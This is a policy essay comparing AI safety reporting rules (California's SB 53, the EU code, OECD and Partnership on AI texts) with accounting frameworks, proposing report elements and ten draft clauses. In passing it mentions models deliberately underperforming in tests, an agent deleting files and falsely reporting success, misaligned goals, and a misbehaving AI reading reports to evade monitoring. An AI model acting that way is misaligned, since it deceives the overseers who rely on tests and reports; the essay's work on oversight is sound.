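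The other voluntary text, Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), is a July draft from a non-profit whose members include AI companies, academics and civil society groups. It is meant to help companies decide what to say about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. Of the four texts, its vocabulary is closest to accounting's, since it lists consistency, comparability, faithful representation and verifiability as principles of information quality.

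| | SB 53 | EU code | OECD framework | Partnership on AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevance** | A list of required topics | All test results relevant to understanding the risks | Questions on 11 actions | Material information, judged by users' decisions |
| **Faithful representation** | Ban on materially false or misleading statements | Accurate tests that can stand in for behaviour elsewhere | Reporters attest that their answers are accurate | Named, not defined |
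| **Comparability** | "Standardized" reporting, in the opening findings | Scores compared across versions, settings and human baselines | A standard structure | Named, not defined |
| **Verifiability** | A summary of how far outside evaluators were involved | Reproducible tests and sample transcripts | Listing is not certification | Named, not defined |
| **Timeliness** | Deadlines for reports and incidents | Deadlines and updates | A report at least every 12 months | Not named |
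| **Understandability** | Clear and conspicuous publication | Information needed to understand the results | Questions that guide the answers | Warning that long disclosures can obscure material facts |
| **Order of priority** | None | None | None apparent | None |

The Partnership on AI draft relies on existing definitions of materiality and says companies should disregard any requirement in a standard that would produce immaterial information. That may keep a sustainability report short, but in an unaudited safety report, the developer alone would judge what it could omit. The draft also lists consistency and comparability as equals, whereas FASB treats consistency as a means to comparability.

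An annex to the draft lists regulators, business customers and developers, insurers and safety researchers as the primary audiences for system cards, and investors and civil society groups as secondary ones. Partnership on AI sorted these audiences by who uses each report, whereas the IASB chose as its primary users those who need the information and cannot demand it. A regulator with legal powers can therefore be a primary audience in the annex but not in accounting.

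The OECD relies mainly on the honesty of the organisations that report to it. Its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires them to attest that their information is accurate and true to the best of their knowledge. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the public reports should let readers compare organisations' practices, but that the OECD does not endorse or certify the organisations it lists.

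### Quality standards in the EU code and SB 53

The EU code has the most detailed quality standard, but it applies to tests rather than to reports. Samwald and colleagues call the standard "high scientific and technical rigour" and divide it into three parts:

- *Internal validity:* the results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting.
- *External validity:* the results are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside that setting.
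- *Reproducibility:* other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The code gives no guidance on what to do when these parts conflict. For example, a trial in which amateurs attempt laboratory work may be a good guide to real attacks but would take another team months to repeat, while a multiple-choice quiz is easy to repeat but a poor guide to what anyone could do in a laboratory.

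The code also requires developers to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This makes it harder for them to show only flattering examples. But if a marking error affects 10 per cent of the transcripts, the chance that five samples include an affected one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With 30 samples it would be 96 per cent. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it may not know that it needs them.

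SB 53 protects the quality of information mainly by prohibiting bad information. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the text in AGORA also forbids large developers to make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an amendment added an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith.

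The exemption makes the ban narrower than accounting's requirement that information be free from error. A fault in its marking software might lead a developer to report that its safeguards miss 2 per cent of dangerous requests when they actually miss 20 per cent. If its staff had taken reasonable care, the developer probably would not have broken the law. But readers would still have the wrong figure, and SB 53 does not expressly require the developer to correct it.

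A comment on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Large developers cannot avoid the subject entirely, because they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, but they can keep those summaries vague. A statement such as "we consider the risk acceptable" would be very hard to prove false. The ban therefore works better if companies also have to make definite statements.

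None of the four texts appears to rank the qualities or say which should give way when they conflict. California's legislature wanted reporting to be objective, timely and accurate, but a developer may have to choose between timeliness and accuracy if it discovers the day before a release that one of its scores is wrong and will take two weeks to correct. SB 53 does not say whether the developer should delay the release, leave out the score or publish it with a warning. Under FASB's ranking, the developer at least could not present the score as correct to be on time.

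The EU code comes closest to stating an overall purpose. Its recitals require readers to interpret every commitment in light of the objective of assessing and reducing systemic risk. This helps when the wording is unclear, but the objective is about managing risk rather than reporting, so it does not specify whose decisions the information should serve.

### Model, deployment or developer

Accountants decide which organisation a report covers before they decide what goes into it. A parent company normally includes its subsidiaries in its accounts, since it could otherwise hide its debts by moving them into a subsidiary.

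A safety report could cover a model, a deployment or a whole developer. A deployment is one version of a model together with its tools, safeguards and users. The distinction between a model and a deployment matters because the same model is more dangerous when it has access to a company's servers than when it only answers questions.

The EU code uses "model" in two senses. The word normally refers to all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. In comparisons between models, it refers to a single version. A report could therefore present a risk estimate for all the versions next to a score for only one, and describe both as results for "the model".

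Developers use their models internally before the release that triggers a public report under California's SB 53. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff could use from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Developers normally have to send the state a confidential summary of internal risks only every three months, so a model's entire period of internal use can fall between two summaries.

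Delaney and colleagues, most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote their guide to suit SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code. They are concerned with two dangers: a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses or steals one. For each danger, the developer should say whether the model or person has the means, the motive and the opportunity to do harm. The developer would decide when to report by asking three questions:

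1. *Is the system riskier than anything the developer has released?* It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or result from a new kind of training that makes bad intentions harder to rule out. If not, the developer has only its basic legal duties.
2. *Has something undermined the previous argument that internal use is safe?* If so, the developer sends the regulator an update within 14 days.
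3. *Have three months passed since the last report?* If so, it sends a routine report, which may be much like the last one.

The routine report is for changes that are each too small to trigger an update. If an internal coding agent gets 3 per cent better every week, it will be about 43 per cent better after 12 weeks, though no single week's gain would have seemed important.

The guide is weaker on what to compare the risk with. Delaney and colleagues would have developers argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools. But the developer's own releases raise that baseline. If it releases five models in turn, each posing 10 per cent more risk than the public models before it, the risk will have grown by 61 per cent. A report should therefore state the total risk as well as the added risk.

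*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal law from the advocacy group ARI, would cover the period before release by defining "deployment" to include internal use. Developers would also report to the government on how far they had automated their own AI research, both every quarter and within four business days of a material change.

Brundage and colleagues argue for examining the whole organisation. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one part of a system and draws a conclusion about all of it. In their view, risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and company governance, and a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. After the Medicare breach, for example, a report on OpenAI's public products could have been entirely correct and still left out the internal agent responsible.

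However, a report that gave only company-wide figures would also hide such an agent. Suppose a developer has a chatbot with 10 serious failures in a billion conversations and an internal agent with 5 in 10,000 tasks. The company-wide rate is about 1 in 67 million, but the agent's rate is 1 in 2,000. The best solution is to make the developer the reporting unit, so that it cannot leave out internal systems, and to require every claim to name the deployment it covers. Listed companies similarly publish one set of accounts with separate figures for their main lines of business.

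### The elements of a safety report

Accounting frameworks also define the things that reports describe, which accountants call elements. Roughly, an asset is a resource that a company controls now because of a past event, and a liability is a present duty to hand over a resource, also because of a past event. So a shop cannot list next year's sales as an asset, even if its owner is confident of making them.

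Safety reports need similar definitions, or developers could put a finding under whichever heading looked best. The following definitions are this reference's own proposal:

| Element | Definition |
|---|---|
| Capability | What a specified version of a model can achieve, with stated tools, attempts and human help, when people make a strong effort to bring it out |
| Behavioural tendency | How often a specified deployment behaves in a certain way, in a stated range of situations, without anyone asking for that behaviour |
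| Safeguard | A measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, and that could fail or be removed |
| Remaining risk | The probability and severity of harm to people from a model's use, theft or loss of control, given the evidence on how well the safeguards work |
| Incident | An event outside a controlled test in which a model caused harm or got past a restriction on what it may do |

**Capability.** The definition has to cover a model that succeeds only occasionally. If a model breaks into a computer system in 1 per cent of attempts, an attacker who can automatically run 300 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), so for that attacker's purposes the model has the capability. But if the task is growing a pathogen and each failed attempt takes a month, a 1 per cent success rate is almost useless. The definition covers both cases because the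 developer must state the number of attempts. It also covers a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, although the testers may not discover its abilities.

**Behavioural tendency.** A coding agent that deletes a customer's files and then reports that the task is complete may have misunderstood its instructions, or it may have been hiding a mistake. Delaney and colleagues' guide covers misbehaviour, in which a model intentionally pursues goals its developer did not want, but not ordinary errors. The EU code lists both unreliability and misalignment as tendencies.

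The proposed definition follows the EU code here, because this lets anyone count deleted files without having to establish what the model intended, which nobody can do reliably. A rate of deletions could, however, mix cases of harmless confusion with much more worrying ones, so a developer should report its evidence about the cause separately.

**Safeguard.** Under the definitions above, a model's trained refusals of harmful requests are a safeguard and not a tendency, because the users asked for the harmful behaviour. They are hard to classify because refusing is also something the model tends to do, so a developer could count the same refusals twice. For example, if a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and a separate filter blocks 90 of the remaining 100, 10 get through. If the developer also listed the model's "90 per cent tendency to refuse" as a third layer of protection, it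 would claim that only one gets through.

**Remaining risk.** Theft is the difficult case, because a filter on the developer's servers gives no protection once someone has copied the weights. Say the chance of a disaster through the product on sale is 1 in 100,000 a year, the chance of theft is 1 in 100 a year, and the chance that thieves then cause a disaster is 1 in 500. Theft adds 1/100 × 1/500, or 2 in 100,000, so a report that considered only the product would omit two-thirds of the risk.

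Remaining risk is the element that differs most from anything in accounting. A liability is the company's own duty and comes from a past event, whereas remaining risk falls mainly on other people and concerns events that may never happen.

**Incident.** During a test, a model may attack what it takes to be a simulated company when a set-up mistake has connected it to a real one. This counts as an incident as soon as the model reaches the real company, even if it does no damage, because the test is no longer controlled. An attack that stays inside the simulation is a test result.

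According to the State Assembly's analysis, California's legislators instead amended SB 53 to limit some categories of critical incident to those that actually cause harm. That spares officials trivial reports but also removes early warnings. The Medicare breach counts under the proposed definition, although it probably fell below the American thresholds. Events that a safeguard stopped at the last moment should have their own heading. The EU code calls them near misses and defines them as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

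### Ten draft clauses

The following clauses are also this reference's own proposal, and no board, regulator or developer has adopted them. A reason and a comparison with accounting follow each clause.

1. *A safety report should help the public, and the researchers, journalists, small businesses and governments that cannot demand information from the developer, to judge the risk from its models and how well it manages that risk.* These readers may suffer the harm and have few other ways to learn about it. Accounting frameworks serve investors and creditors, who have chosen to put money at risk.

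2. *Information must be both relevant and faithful, and no amount of comparability, verifiability, timeliness or clarity can make up for the lack of either.* A misleading figure does more damage if it is easy to compare and arrives on time. This is the same as accounting's ranking.

3. *A finding is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably change these readers' view of the harm people face, considering both its probability and its severity.* An unlikely disaster can matter more than a certain but minor injury. Accountants judge an item partly against the size of the company, which this clause ignores.

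4. *A developer must report on all the frontier models it uses or supplies, including those it uses only internally, and must name the deployment that each claim covers.* The same model can be safe in one deployment and dangerous in another. Company accounts add everything up into totals, which would mean little for risks as different as fraud and biological weapons.

5. *A developer may be cautious in choosing safeguards but must describe the danger neutrally, and must say whether it found a capability or could not rule it out.* Readers cannot work out what the developer believes from its safeguards alone. This is closer to FASB's position than to the IASB's, which says that prudence supports neutrality.

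6. *A developer that tries and fails to measure something material must report the failure and the next best evidence.* Readers might otherwise take silence as a sign of safety. FASB's procedure moves on to the next type of information without requiring the preparer to mention the failure.

7. *Each main conclusion must come with its assumptions, the grade of its weakest significant evidence, the strongest argument against it and the name of anyone independent who checked it.* Most readers cannot investigate the conclusion themselves. Accounting grades only fair values in this way, and it does not require companies to argue against their own figures, as Delaney and colleagues recommend for AI developers.

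8. *A developer must list every material change to its tests, thresholds and promises, say whether it made them stricter or looser, and apply the new version to at least one earlier model where possible.* Readers otherwise cannot distinguish a change in the models from a change in the method. IAS 8 is less demanding, because a company that changes an estimate leaves its past figures alone.

9. *A developer must withhold details that would help attackers more than defenders, but not the existence of a failure, how often it happened or what the developer concluded from it.* People who never see the report could die because of a careless disclosure. Accounting's cost constraint has no separate limit for harm to third parties.

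10. *When comparability, verifiability, timeliness and understandability conflict, the developer must favour whichever matters most for the decision that is hardest to reverse, and must say what it gave up.* Readers can revise other decisions when better information arrives. Accounting boards do not rank these four characteristics and leave such conflicts to judgement.

A developer could faithfully describe reckless practices and comply with all ten clauses, because this document would not determine how safe a model has to be. ARI separates checking whether a developer follows its safety framework from checking whether the framework is good enough, and would never let the government delegate the second check. Better reports would supply evidence for both checks.

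### Objections to clauses 4 and 10

The strongest objection to clause 4 is that information about unreleased models is most useful to competitors and thieves. If a developer reveals that an internal model can do several weeks of research without help, competitors learn that this is possible and thieves learn that the weights are worth stealing. California's legislators seem to have taken this danger seriously, since they exempted the summaries of internal risks from the state's public records law. Delaney and colleagues would put information about insider threats in a separate confidential document, because a disloyal employee could use a description of the monitoring to avoid it. They also suggest that developers consider whether a misbehaving AI system might read the report.

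Clause 4 determines what a report covers, but clause 9 lets the developer keep dangerous details out of the public version. The public could still learn how many internal deployments are riskier than anything on sale, what the developer concluded about them and whether any had caused an incident. Competitors would learn something from this too, so a developer that was far ahead would have good reason to object. Publishing a few months late would reduce the problem, but readers would then learn of some dangers only after the most important decisions had been made. Regulators should get the full report without that delay.

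One objection to clause 10 is that almost any harm is irreversible for its victims. One developer could use the clause to avoid outside checks, which take time, by calling every warning urgent, and another could use it to delay bad news by calling every mistake permanent. Both would be following the wording. If the clause can justify opposite choices, it has the same weakness that critics find in accounting's list of qualities.

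The clause is more definite if the developer applies it to one decision at a time. In the earlier example of a flaw in hospital software, suppose a developer planning to publish a model's weights suspects that the model can exploit the flaw, but outside testers need another 30 days to confirm this. Publishing the weights is irreversible, so verifiability should come first for that decision, and the developer should wait for the testers. The hospitals have to decide whether to start work on a repair. They can stop that work if the suspicion proves wrong, but an attack on an unprotected hospital could kill patients. Timeliness should therefore come first for the hospitals, and the developer should warn them immediately and say that nobody has confirmed the finding.

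Reasonable people could disagree about whether a release is reversible when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. A board could publish worked examples to narrow the disagreement. The developer's duty to say what it gave up would also help, because critics could see that it had chosen speed over checking and ask whether the decision was really that urgent.
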